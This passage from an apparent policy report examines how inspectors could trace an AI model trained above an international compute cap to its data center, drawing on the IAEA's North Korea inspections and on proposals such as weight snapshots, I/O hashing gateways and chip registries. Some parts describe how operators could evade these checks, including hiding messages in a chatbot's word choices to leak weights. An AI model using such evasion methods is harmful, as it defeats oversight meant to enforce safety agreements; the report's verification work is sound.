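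A synchronized run on the scale of Epoch AI's design would probably be detectable. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argue that only about a dozen companies own enough data centers for a frontier run, even across several locations, and that governments could track their chip purchases. Cloud companies know which customers rent a lot of computing power, and could share that information to detect a customer who splits a run among them. Laying the fiber also takes large construction projects. Microsoft alone has signed fiber deals worth more than $10 billion, according to Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis.

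These arguments are much weaker for loosely coupled runs near a low cap. The Covenant-72B participants needed no new fiber, and many companies can afford eight chips. However, the participants exchanged updates through storage accounts at one company, Cloudflare. Cloudflare's records could have linked them, since each participant would have uploaded a file about every 21 minutes.

Contracts can also link sites if they show that the same customer rented chips from several operators for the same months. Matching dates alone are poor evidence because there are many pairs of sites to compare. Sixty candidate sites make 1,770 pairs, and if 2% of them had matching rental dates by chance, investigators would have about 35 false leads. A match in both the dates and the customer is far less likely to be a coincidence.

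Interruptions may be more distinctive than start dates. In an ordinary synchronized run, a power failure at one site can stop work at all of them, so job logs in different cities would show the same gap. Under Decoupled DiLoCo, however, the other sites can continue.

### Which site to name

The obvious sites for a challenge inspection are the one that did most of the training and any that held the full weights. In a split run, there may be no site that did most of the training, and many sites or none may have held the full weights.

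| Run | Largest share of the computing | Who held the full weights |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-4 340B test | half at each site | both sites |
| Epoch AI's 10 GW design | about 8% at the largest site | all 23 sites |
| Covenant-72B | about 6% for an average participant | every participant |

In other designs, the location of the weights is even weaker evidence of where the model was trained. In Decoupled DiLoCo, each site has a working copy of the model, but the shared version is on ordinary processors that combine the updates. Those processors could be in a building with no AI chips. Epoch AI also describes runs by the company Pluralis Research that split the model among the participants, so none needs to hold all of it.

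The machines that combine the updates may still be the best ones to inspect first. In the design by Douillard, Rush and colleagues, every site regularly reports the number of steps it has taken and tokens it has processed. If the operator kept those messages, inspectors could calculate the training compute from the total tokens. They would also learn which other sites took part. A synchronized run may not have a separate coordinator, but the job records at any one site would probably identify the machines at the others.

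A request naming all 23 sites in Epoch AI's design would give the fullest picture, but it would exceed the MIRI draft's yearly limit of 20 inspections per country because all the sites are in the United States. A better rule might let a request name one site, allow inspectors to continue to any other site that the first site's records show took part, and count the whole run as one inspection. Requiring those records before each further visit makes sense because governments would worry that a single weak accusation could open dozens of buildings to inspection.

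If the run was far over the limit, one site could be enough to prove the violation. The smallest site in Epoch AI's design would do about 3% of the work, or 1.5×10^27 FLOP, which is 1,500 times the limit in the MIRI draft. Stopping the run would be harder, because the other 22 sites could continue training.

### What operators would have to declare

Investigators would have fewer links to reconstruct if operators had already declared their chips. The MIRI draft requires registration and monitoring of every "covered chip cluster", originally defined as one with more computing power than 16 H100s. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the connections between their machines total more than 25 gigabits per second, or if they are networked to work together. The chips in the Nemotron-4 test would therefore count as one cluster even though they were in two cities. A declared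 cluster can span several facilities, although inspectors still have to visit them one at a time.

MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) widened the definition of a covered cluster in April. Clusters with more than 1,280 GB of accelerator memory, the total for 16 H100s, are now covered even if they fall below the computing power threshold. The memory limit is the only change, since the definition already covered networked chips.

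MIRI based the change on a simulator that extrapolates from published experiments to much larger runs. It estimates that the new limit would nearly double the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model on unregistered hardware, but nobody has tested the simulator's predictions at that scale.

The original definition would already have covered the Covenant-72B participants. Eight B200s perform about 18,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which is above the threshold of 15,840 trillion. In countries that had joined the agreement, each participant would have had to register, giving investigators a list of addresses to start from. The list would also include many organizations that had nothing to do with the run, because two ordinary eight-chip servers reach the threshold if their chips are slightly faster than H100s.

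## North Korea, 1992 to 2000: from laboratory samples to named sites

A list of declared sites helps only if the violator's site is on it. In May 1992 North Korea gave a list of seven declared sites to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons. Within months, laboratory tests showed that the declaration was wrong, and inspectors had to work out where else to look. The case is probably the closest precedent for an investigation that starts with a model that broke a compute limit.

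### What the samples proved

North Korea had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 1985, promising not to build nuclear weapons. Its list of nuclear facilities included a small reactor at Yongbyon, a nuclear complex north of the capital, and an unfinished plant there called the Radiochemical Laboratory. A reactor makes plutonium inside its fuel rods, and using that plutonium in a bomb requires extracting it chemically, which is called reprocessing. North Korea said it had reprocessed fuel at the plant only once, in 1990, and had obtained about 100 grams of plutonium, too little for a bomb.

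IAEA inspectors took samples of the plutonium and the waste. They also wiped the insides of the glove boxes, the sealed cabinets in which technicians handle plutonium. *North Korean Plutonium Production* (Albright, 1994) explains what the laboratories found.

One measurement gave dates. Plutonium-241, one of the forms of plutonium in reactor fuel, slowly turns into a different element, americium-241. Reprocessing removes the americium, so freshly separated plutonium contains almost none, and the amount that has built up since then shows how old it is. Half of the plutonium-241 decays in about 14.3 years, which gives

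share converted to americium = 1 − 2^(−years since separation ÷ 14.3).

In a sample measured in 1992, the share would be about 5% if the separation took place in 1991, 9% if in 1990 and 14% if in 1989. The IAEA's results pointed to separate operations in all three years.

The laboratories also compared the plutonium with the waste. The longer fuel stays in a reactor, the more of its plutonium is plutonium-240. Extracted plutonium should therefore have the same share of plutonium-240 as the plutonium left in its waste, but these samples did not match. Hans Blix, the head of the IAEA, told the UN Security Council that they were "like two gloves which don't match" (IAEA, 1993). There had to be other plutonium and other waste somewhere that matched these samples.

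North Korea replied that waste from a small experiment in 1975 had got mixed in. Some American and IAEA officials thought its explanations could account for a few of the discrepancies, but not for the measurements from the glove boxes. The amount of undeclared plutonium was much less certain. The extra fuel would have yielded a few tens of grams at most if it came from an old research reactor, but could have yielded several kilograms if it came from the larger reactor at Yongbyon. Albright thought 6 to 13 kg was possible, enough for one or perhaps two weapons.

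The inspectors had collected the samples inside a particular plant, so they already had a good idea of where the undeclared reprocessing had taken place, although the samples did not show where the missing material was. Investigators who download a model's weights from the internet start with much less information about where the model was trained.

### From missing waste to two sites

The inspectors looked for the waste because it was much harder to hide than the plutonium. Blix pointed out that a few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger than a fist, while separating each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic meters of waste. Albright's estimate of 6 to 13 kg would have meant 1,200 to 2,600 cubic meters of waste, the upper figure being about the volume of an Olympic swimming pool. Inspectors could therefore search for buildings able to store that much, much as they could search for a cluster by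 its power and cooling. Waste storage narrows the search more, because few buildings can hold that much radioactive waste, while thousands have a few megawatts of power.

American satellite pictures showed two places at Yongbyon that fit. Older pictures revealed one of them, an outdoor site with round and square holes in a concrete structure, a pattern typical of waste stores at Soviet-supplied research reactors. The IAEA knew a very similar one near Baghdad. In later pictures, earth covered the North Korean site, the road to it had disappeared, and somebody had planted trees and shrubs. Blix dated this work to the autumn of 1992, but an American official told Albright that it happened shortly before inspections began that year.

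The other place was a building 50 meters long, about 150 meters east of the Radiochemical Laboratory. When two IAEA officials visited it on September 14, 1992, they saw a single storey with some military equipment inside. The older pictures showed two storeys, and trenches that may have held pipes from the laboratory. Builders had later piled earth around the lower storey, and the officials had no equipment that could have detected a basement. This was the second suspicious site that IAEA officials visited. Three days earlier, officials had checked the first and found that it had nothing to do with nuclear work.

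On February 9, 1993, the IAEA formally asked for a special inspection, which goes beyond routine inspections and can include places a state has not declared. It had never before demanded one at an undeclared site. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) gives the wording of the request, which identified the building by its position east of the laboratory and the date of the earlier visit. The request described the other site as across the road from a waste store that inspectors had already seen. It could leave out coordinates because both sides knew the complex.

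### Refusal

North Korea answered that both sites were military and had no nuclear purpose, and objected that the IAEA was using information from a third party. The IAEA replied that its own samples had cast doubt on the declaration, so it could not ignore what it had learned about the two sites. Inspectors enforcing a compute cap could use the same argument. If anyone can download a model and check that it is over the cap, the accused government can't dismiss the whole case as foreign intelligence, even if the data center's address comes from a secret source.

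The IAEA's board looked at the satellite pictures in a closed session and backed the request on February 25. On March 12 North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT. The board declared North Korea in breach of its obligations on April 1 and referred the case to the Security Council. *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA* (Fischer, 1997) reports that the Council voted 13 to 0 in May, with China and Pakistan abstaining, to "invite" North Korea to comply. In June, one day before the withdrawal was due to take effect, the United States persuaded North Korea to suspend it and accept normal inspections of the seven declared sites, but the two suspected waste sites stayed closed.

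The board could find a breach without knowing how much plutonium was missing, because refusing access was itself a violation. Being able to name a data center hall has the same advantage, because anybody can see whether a government has let inspectors in, even though proving that a model was trained there may be very hard.

A second source of evidence disappeared in 1994. The IAEA wanted to measure a few hundred fuel rods from known positions in the reactor, which would have shown whether the fuel had been there since 1986, as North Korea claimed. In May, North Korea began unloading the reactor around the clock, with a machine previously unknown to Western intelligence. It offered to let inspectors sample the rods afterwards in a storage pond. The IAEA refused, because nobody could have told which part of the reactor each rod came from. Inspectors would have the same problem with a warehouse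 of used servers if the operator had kept no record of how they were connected.

That October the United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework. North Korea promised to freeze its reactor and reprocessing plant in return for fuel oil and two modern reactors. It did not have to open the waste sites until much of the work on the new reactors was complete, which Fischer expected to take at least five years. The inspection never took place. In 2002 the IAEA's *Report by the Director General* repeated that the agency could not verify North Korea's 1992 declaration. The next January, North Korea announced its immediate withdrawal from the NPT.

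### The empty tunnels at Kumchang-ri

In August 1998 news reports named another site. According to the Los Angeles Times' *15,000 North Koreans Working on Nuclear Project, Analysts Say*, American intelligence analysts believed that about 15,000 people were building a secret nuclear facility under a mountain 25 miles northeast of Yongbyon. A new reactor or reprocessing plant there would have broken the Agreed Framework. The site was near the village of Kumchang-ri, which the Arms Control Association's *U.S., N. Korea Reach Agreement On Suspect Site Inspection* places 25 miles northwest of Yongbyon. American officials presumably knew the correct location, but anyone relying on the first newspaper stories would have searched on the wrong side of Yongbyon.

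Most of the evidence concerned size, secrecy and water. *Kumchangni*, a page by the Federation of American Scientists, lists a planned excavation of 400,000 cubic meters, large enough for a 200-megawatt reactor. South Korean reports also described a large military force in the area and an artificial lake surrounded by high-voltage wire.

The evidence about electricity was contradictory. In November an American official said there was "no doubt" that the site was for a nuclear weapon, according to the Nautilus Institute's *NAPSNet Daily Report 18 November, 1998* (1998). The official argued that nobody seemed to be building an electrical grid nearby, so whatever went into the tunnels must generate its own power. A month earlier, a South Korean lawmaker had said that newly installed electric wiring helped prove that North Korea was building nuclear facilities at Kumchang and nearby Taechon.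 The American team that eventually visited Kumchang-ri saw a substation. The official and the lawmaker reached similar conclusions from opposite claims about electrical infrastructure, so those claims were probably not what convinced them.

Some experts had doubts from the start. The Nautilus Institute's *NAPSNet Daily Report 24 August, 1998* (1998) relayed a report that specialists at the US Defense Intelligence Agency thought the tunnels might have an industrial or ordinary military purpose. Quinones, a former State Department desk officer for North Korea who had traveled widely there, wrote in *North Korea's Underground Construction* that the country put many kinds of facilities underground. He also suspected that intelligence officials had leaked the story to influence policy, and recommended an inspection before anyone drew conclusions.

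His point about underground construction greatly affects the odds. Suppose one in a hundred of North Korea's big tunneling projects was nuclear, and all the nuclear ones showed these signs, as did one in ten of the others. A project with the signs would then have only about a 9% chance of being nuclear. The same reasoning applies to a large, hot, well-guarded building full of computers.

### What access cost and what it settled

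North Korea first asked for $300 million to let Americans visit the underground site at Geumchang-ri. In March 1999 it accepted a project to improve its potato harvest instead. American officials insisted that food aid was humanitarian and unrelated to the visit, but critics saw a link. NTI's *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility* reports that North Korea received 600,000 tons of food after the inspection. The food was worth about $300 million, roughly the amount North Korea had first asked for.

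Fourteen Americans reached the site on May 20, nine months after the first news reports, and spent three days there. The State Department's report, reprinted in Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (1999), says they measured and filmed all the underground areas of the main complex. Almost all the tunnels were bare rock, and the team found no sign that anyone had ever installed equipment. The United States concluded that the site contained no plutonium reactor or reprocessing plant, even an unfinished one. The tunnels were unsuitable for a reactor like the one at Yongbyon and poorly designed for reprocessing. A second team found them still empty a year later, according to the *State Department Release on Visit to North Korean Facility* (2000).

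The visits did not establish what North Korea had intended the tunnels for. In Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Reassured on Suspect Site as Perry Visits North Korea* (1999), an American spokesman says that construction was not far enough along for equipment to be expected. According to the technical review, the site could also house a nuclear facility in future if it were substantially modified. The tunnels could therefore still have been an early stage of a nuclear project, but the confident statements of 1998 had gone far beyond the evidence.

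Even before the visit, the suspicion and a North Korean missile test led some members of Congress to threaten to cut funding for the fuel oil. Losing that funding could have ended the Agreed Framework. An accusation against the wrong data center could put a compute agreement at risk in the same way.

The mistake's effect on later American claims is harder to judge. In October 2002 the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, another route to a bomb. According to Pollack (2003), in *The United States, North Korea, and the End of the Agreed Framework*, the American envoy gave North Korea no specific evidence. PBS NewsHour's *North Korea Reportedly Operating Secret Nuclear Facility* (2003) describes a further claim, that krypton-85, a gas released during plutonium production, had revealed a second plant at an unknown location. The evidence was inconclusive, and South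 Korean officials played it down. Anyone who remembered the empty tunnels had a reason to ask for more proof, but there were other reasons for doubt, and these are hard to separate.

The mistake about Kumchang-ri was a poor guide to whether the enrichment claim was true, because North Korea did go on to enrich uranium. In September 2026 the IAEA reported a new enrichment building at Yongbyon, with room for up to 28 sets of centrifuges, and an expanded annex at a second site, Kangson, according to The Korea Times' *North Korea builds new Yongbyon uranium enrichment facility, IAEA says* (2026).

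### How precisely a treaty wants the place named

Two later treaties specify how to name a place for inspection. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member request a challenge inspection of a site in another member state. Under its verification annex, the requesting state must designate the site as specifically as possible, with a diagram tied to geographic coordinates, to the nearest second if possible (one second of latitude is about 31 meters). The requesting state must also specify a perimeter that runs at least 10 meters outside any building.

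The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty allows a much rougher location, because earthquake sensors can detect an underground explosion without showing exactly where it happened. Inspectors may search one continuous area of up to 1,000 square kilometers, no more than 50 km across in any direction.

| Procedure | How precisely the request names the place | Has anyone used it? |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA special inspection in North Korea | two sites, described by nearby landmarks | requested in 1993, refused |
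| Chemical Weapons Convention challenge inspection | coordinates and a perimeter | no known request since the treaty took effect in 1997 |
| Test-ban treaty inspection | an area of up to 1,000 km² | no, because the treaty is not in force |

The test ban can't take effect until certain named countries have all ratified it, and several, including the United States and China, have not. Its inspectors have only held exercises, such as a large one in Jordan in 2014, so there is no record of how well either of the newer procedures works against a government that wants to hide something.

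The chemical rules look like a better model for data centers than the test-ban rules. Test-ban inspectors can search a wide area because they are looking for traces of a single explosion, and almost nothing else produces such traces. An area of the same size could contain scores of lawful data centers. Loudoun County in Virginia, which has one of the world's densest concentrations, covers only about 1,350 square kilometers. Many clues in AI cases point to areas larger than 1,000 square kilometers. Signal delays from Singapore and Kuala Lumpur could only place a chip within an area 18 times that size, and Inner Mongolia, where an American official placed DeepSeek's chips, is more than 1,000 times that size.

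But the chemical rules are slow for this purpose. The inspected state can propose a different perimeter, and can keep inspectors outside the perimeter for up to 108 hours after they arrive at the border. During that time it must record the vehicles that leave, and inspectors can check them. That would make it difficult to drive away 40 racks of servers, but would not stop an operator from erasing the job logs.

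### Bare rock and empty halls

Radioactive evidence lasts much longer than a data center's records. Americium-241 has a half-life of more than 400 years, and reprocessing waste remains recognizable for decades. Trace impurities in the Yongbyon reactor's graphite also change as the reactor makes plutonium, so physicists could use graphite samples to estimate the total produced. A five-year delay was bad for the IAEA, but any waste there would still have been worth sampling. A data-center operator, by contrast, can wipe its disks in an afternoon and move the servers within days. In the nine months between the first reports about Kumchang-ri and the American visit, a developer could have completed three consecutive 90-day training runs.

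The bare rock at Kumchang-ri was good evidence that no reactor had ever operated there. An empty data hall is weaker evidence that no training took place, because a hall with working power and cooling could have held 3,000 chips the month before. Even if the chips are still there, they have lawful uses, so an undeclared hall full of them would be a violation only if the agreement required the operator to declare them. In North Korea, an undeclared store of reprocessing waste would have been a violation in itself.

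## Records that would tie the chips in a building to a model

Training leaves no lasting waste as reprocessing does, but engineers could design chips and data centers that record what ran on them. Yonadav Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way to do this that much of the later work builds on. (Chinchilla is a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022.)

### Snapshots of the weights

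During training, each chip holds part of the model's weights in its memory. In Shavit's design, the chip's built-in software (firmware) pauses the work at random moments and copies those weights to storage that the operator controls. The timing must be random because an operator who knew the schedule could swap in fake weights just before each copy. The firmware also computes a hash of the weights, a short code that can reveal whether the copy was later altered. Anyone with the same data can recompute the hash, but changing a single number in the data gives a completely different one, and nobody can work out the data from the hash. The chip stores the hash where only the firmware can write, or sends it to a server that the inspectors trust.

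Inspectors later pick chips at random from a directory of owners. They check each chip's serial number, look for signs of tampering and read the hashes. The operator then has to produce the weights behind each hash, along with a training transcript. The transcript contains the settings, the training data in order, and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Inspectors rerun a few short stretches of training, each starting from one checkpoint, and see whether the result is close to the next checkpoint. The match won't be exact because small hardware effects make even identical runs diverge.

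An inspector can't identify a downloaded model by looking up its hash in the chips' logs. A snapshot from day 40 of a 90-day run contains weights that changed over the remaining 50 days, so its hash won't match any part of the finished model. Inspectors therefore need the operator's files, which would let them follow the checkpoints to the released model or compare the stored weights with the released ones, as in a lineage test. If the operator refuses to provide them, Shavit would treat the refusal as a sign of guilt, as in a financial audit. The inspectors would still have unexplained hashes from the building's chips in the right months, which is weaker evidence than a match but probably enough to justify a thorough search.

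A developer might also report one long run as several short ones, each below the cap, by presenting the final weights of one run as the random starting weights of the next. To prevent this, Shavit would require every run to start from a known random-number generator and a short seed. If developers also had to register their seeds, inspectors could recreate the starting weights of every declared run and look for their faint trace in a released model. Unemployment Labs did this for the Chinese models, but had to try about 6 trillion combinations. A register of seeds would let inspectors trace an over-cap model to the declared run it grew out of, and so to the site, but it wouldn't help with a run that the developer never declared.

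### How many chips to check

If a share *p* of the chips took part in the run, a random sample of *n* chips misses all of them with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*.

| Share of chips that took part | Sample for a 90% chance of finding one | Sample for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 7 |
| 10% | 22 | 44 |
| 1% | 230 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 4,603 |

This assumes that every chip in the run holds a snapshot that is evidence of the violation. If a chip takes one snapshot every ten days on average, the rate in Shavit's examples, it has about a 5% chance of taking none in a month (e^−3) and about a 0.01% chance of taking none in 90 days (e^−9). Snapshots from before the run reached the limit don't show that it broke the limit, so Shavit's estimates cover only runs of at least twice the limit.

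A training run far above 10^25 FLOP is easier to catch than one near it. For a limit of about 10^25 FLOP, Shavit estimates that inspectors would have to check 232,000 chips a year out of an assumed 10 million worldwide. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, this would take 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. A lower limit requires more checks, so the 10^24 FLOP limit in the MIRI draft would take about 2,300 inspectors.

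Investigators who start with a released model and a list of suspects need far fewer checks. Suppose there are 60 candidate sites, and the run used a tenth of the chips at the site where the model was trained. Checking 22 chips at each site, or 1,320 in total, would give investigators a 90% chance of finding the right one. If they had already used the hardware fingerprint to cut the list to 15 sites, they would need to check only 330 chips for the same chance. Operators who don't want foreign inspectors in the building could send the selected servers to a neutral place, which Shavit suggests as an alternative to visits.

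Shavit's paper is an outline that leaves some problems unsolved. One is that AI chips also do other work, such as climate modeling, and the firmware has no simple way to distinguish this work from training. Until it does, some chips would have to be exempt from logging, and a violator would want to train on those.

Researchers have tested part of the transcript check on small models. In 2023, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models’ Training Data*, used the fact that a model briefly does unusually well on text it has just trained on. They measured this with the model's loss, a score for how badly it predicts a text:

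memorization = average loss on unseen text − loss on the training text

In experiments with GPT-2 and with Pythia models of up to a billion parameters, memorization of each batch of text peaked at the first checkpoint after the model trained on it. The pattern breaks if a developer invents checkpoints or reports a lot of data that the model never trained on. The tests caught every attack that other researchers had published by then, using as little as 1.3% of the original training compute. For the hypothetical run of 5×10^25 FLOP, 1.3% would occupy about 100 B200s for three months. Choi and colleagues warn that their methods are not provably robust, so a developer with a new trick might still get a false transcript accepted.

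### Hashing everything that enters and leaves

Most existing chips lack the kind of firmware Shavit needs, but inspectors could monitor the cables instead. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a gateway that hashes all data passing between a cluster and the outside world. The inspectors receive only the hashes, while the operator keeps the data. Later the inspectors choose a hash, and the operator has to send the matching data to a secure facility, which reruns the work to see whether it gives the same result.

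Neither side has to trust the other's equipment. Optical splitters divide the light in the fiber, so the operator can check that only hashes reach the inspectors, and the inspectors can check that nobody has altered them. The gateway also overwrites unused parts of each data packet and sends packets on a fixed schedule, so the operator can't hide messages in the unused parts or in the timing.

The gateway's records could, in principle, link a released model to a site more directly than snapshots could. If the finished model left the cluster as the same file that the developer later published, inspectors could hash the public file in the same way and search each site's records for a match from before the release date. But compressing or encrypting the file first would change every hash. The developer could also carry the model out on a hard drive, as the Chinese engineers did in Malaysia,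 and the gateway would have no record of it. Preventing that would take physical security, which Cankaya and colleagues assume someone else provides.

Nobody has built the gateway yet. The researchers' software simulation handled about 39 megabits per second. They estimate that a cluster of 100,000 chips serving users would send out about 40 gigabytes per second, roughly 8,000 times as much. Other teams have built equipment that cleans up network traffic at 100 gigabits per second, and Cankaya and colleagues think a few engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months.

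The largest remaining leak is through the model's answers. A chatbot can often choose between several acceptable words, and an operator can use those choices to encode a message. In the worst case, 200,000 chips could leak about 40 megabits per second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Making the answers exactly reproducible would prevent most of this leakage, and DeepSeek published software along those lines with V4.

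### Recognizing an individual chip

Snapshots and gateway records are useful only if inspectors can identify the chips. Smugglers can move serial-number stickers with a hair dryer, as prosecutors allege in the dummy-server case, but a chip's internal timing would be much harder to copy.

In *Non-Uniform L2 Cache Latency Across the Streaming Multiprocessors of an NVIDIA L40*, Alpay and Başaran (2026) measured how long each of a chip's 142 streaming multiprocessors took to fetch data from a shared memory. The times ranged from 222 to 339 clock cycles, depending on where the multiprocessor and the data were on the chip. A second L40's average differed by only 0.28 cycles, but its times followed a different pattern, and software told the two chips apart every time. This pattern is unrelated to the hardware fingerprint in a model's weights, which shows only the type of chip.

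The pattern also seems stable, at least for a few hours. In *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, Alpay and Alpay (2026) ran an RTX 5090 at full load for six hours, and its timings typically varied by only 0.09 cycles. They tested five rented chips in all, and combined the method with measurements of signal delay to place a B200 within 44 km of its claimed data center.

Two L40s are a very small sample for a system that might cover 10 million chips, and six hours is short compared with a chip's working life. They also ran different versions of Nvidia's driver software, which slightly weakens the comparison. Still, inspectors would mostly compare a chip with its own earlier measurement, which is easier than finding it among millions. They would need that measurement before the chip went missing, and an operator can always refuse to run the test. Alpay and Alpay acknowledge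 that the method isn't tamper-proof.

### Accounting for chip time

An operator can also clear a site by showing that its chips were doing other work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls this compute accounting. The operator records every job, and inspectors check the records, partly by rerunning some of the jobs. The two sides then add up the chip time that remains unexplained. If there is too little for a violation, inspectors rule out the site.

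How much the operator has to explain depends on the size of the run. A site with 10,000 B200s has 900,000 chip-days in a 90-day period. The run of 5×10^25 FLOP takes about 735,000 chip-days, so the operator could rule out having hosted the whole run by accounting for 19% of the site's chip-days. A run of 10^24 FLOP takes only about 14,700, so the operator would have to account for more than 98%. Records with gaps of a few percent, which seem likely at a busy data center, could rule out the larger run but not the smaller one.

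*Verifying International Agreements on AI* combines such methods in six layers, so that an operator who defeats one still has to defeat the others. Three layers use equipment, namely security features in the chips, taps on the network between them, and sensors that measure things like power. The other three rely on people, through whistleblowing, interviews and intelligence work. According to the paper, the human layers are closest to ready, and the remaining work on the equipment includes designing suitable taps and sensors, building small clusters that both sides trust, and adding better security to leading chips. The paper covers only projects that use thousands of chips for several months, but about 160 B200s could exceed the limit in the MIRI draft in 90 days.

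Harack and colleagues deliberately assume harder conditions, including training that works well across many small data centers. The scheme they think could be ready within a few years needs new monitoring hardware in data centers. It also needs a data center that all parties have checked, where the parties can examine secret data without revealing it.

### A register of addresses

A chip registry needs much less new technology. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes giving each advanced chip a unique ID and having makers, sellers and resellers report every transfer, with random audits added later. In *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment*, US Representative Bill Foster describes legislation that would make manufacturers and distributors keep a database of where their chips are and report any found elsewhere. The Chip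 Security Act, which would require location checks on exported chips, would also let the Commerce Department collect data from exporters and monitor how buyers use the chips, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*.

The MIRI draft has the most detailed rules. Within 120 days, each country would have to move its covered clusters into declared facilities and submit a register of their chips, with locations, types, quantities and any serial numbers. It would then have to update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Broken chips would count as working ones until inspectors had certified their destruction, which would stop an owner from reporting working chips as scrap and using them elsewhere.

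For medium-sized models, the draft would create a record that investigators lack today, linking each training run to a facility. Developers would have to report any run above 10^22 FLOP in advance, with its code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors at the facility would have to approve it in writing. The agreement's technical body could ask for checkpoints during the run. If someone later released a model that exceeded the compute cap, investigators could compare it with those checkpoints. A match would point to the data center where the model was trained, while finding none would suggest that the developer had trained it in secret from the start.

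### When the chips are not on the register

One objection is that a violator would use undeclared chips. Cankaya and colleagues exclude these from their scope. Shavit noted in 2023 that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips without the necessary security features, and that governments might never find some of them.

Good records would still help by changing where investigators look. Suppose investigators start with a two-thirds chance that the training took place at one of 60 declared sites and a one-third chance that it took place at an undeclared one. The records show no violation at any of the 60 sites, but if the training did take place at one of them, there is a 5% chance that the records would miss it. The chance that the site is undeclared rises from 33% to about 91%, and investigators can turn from the 60 sites to looking for missing chips.

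In Shavit's version of a chip registry, inspectors follow chips from the factory, and the last registered holder is responsible for any that disappear. This is practical because few factories make advanced chips. Shavit counted fewer than two dozen in 2023. An investigator would have the names of the companies that couldn't account for their chips, which is much better than knowing only a region like Southeast Asia. The investigator would still have to find the data center, though, and the list of companies could be long. A registry that had lost track of only 0.1% of 10 million chips would be missing 10,000, enough for three clusters of 3,000. The registry would also depend on China letting inspectors into its chip factories.

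For undeclared sites, Scher and colleagues rely on intelligence, sales records, interviews with technicians and challenge inspections. They think that clusters equivalent to more than 100,000 H100s are hard to hide and that intelligence services can probably find those of around 10,000. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000 and expect those below 100 to be quite difficult to find. Someone could therefore break their limit in a cluster they doubt anyone could find from outside. If inspectors did find the cluster, failing to declare it would itself be a violation.

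The draft is weaker once somebody has found a suspicious site. A council must approve challenge inspections by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China, so either could apparently block an inspection on its own territory. North Korea's refusal of access in 1993 was a breach that the IAEA could report to the Security Council, whereas a veto under this draft would be suspicious but a normal use of the rules.

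### Secrecy and storage

Training data and unreleased weights are among a developer's most valuable secrets. In Shavit's design, inspectors would at first receive only hashes of the transcript. The operator would later load the real files into a cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection, where approved programs would check them. Choi and colleagues instead assume in their tests that inspectors can see everything and will keep it safe, an arrangement few rival governments would accept.

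Hashes can leak information too. If a hash covers only one word of a chatbot's answer, inspectors can hash every possible word in advance and find the match. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a single specialized machine could guess normal text of up to about seven tokens within a month, and they recommend packaging at least ten tokens together. Covering a hundred packets with each hash would also solve the problem.

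The register itself may be harder for governments to accept. It would list the location of nearly all of a country's AI computing power, including any that its military uses. Scher and colleagues see an advantage in this, because declared chips are easier to disable if a country breaks the agreement, but a general might see the register as a list of targets. The 1991 START treaty offers a precedent, since under it the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged the coordinates of their strategic weapons in a classified agreement. The MIRI draft also gives foreign inspectors less physical access to sensitive sites. That may be necessary to get governments to sign, but a government planning a violation would have good reason to call its data center sensitive.

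Storage is a smaller problem. A typical hash is 32 bytes, so a year of hashes from 10 million chips, at one snapshot every ten days, would fit in about 12 gigabytes. The snapshots themselves are much larger. For the hypothetical run on 8,200 B200s, they would fill at most about 14 petabytes, which would take roughly €250,000 of hard drives at the price Cankaya and colleagues use. Recording all traffic would cost more. They estimate that a cluster of 100,000 chips would produce up to 200 petabytes of hashes and 1,260 petabytes of data in a year, but storing the data would cost less than 1% as much as the data center.

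A year may be too short, however. DeepSeek probably did most of V4's training in the winter of 2025–26 or the autumn before, and Unemployment Labs didn't publish its analysis until November 2026. By then, an operator under a one-year rule could legally have deleted the earliest files. Two or three years would be safer, and inspectors would need to keep old versions of the chip register for as long. Inspectors should also keep their own copies of the hashes. An operator could still wipe the disks, but would then have to explain why the data behind those hashes was missing.
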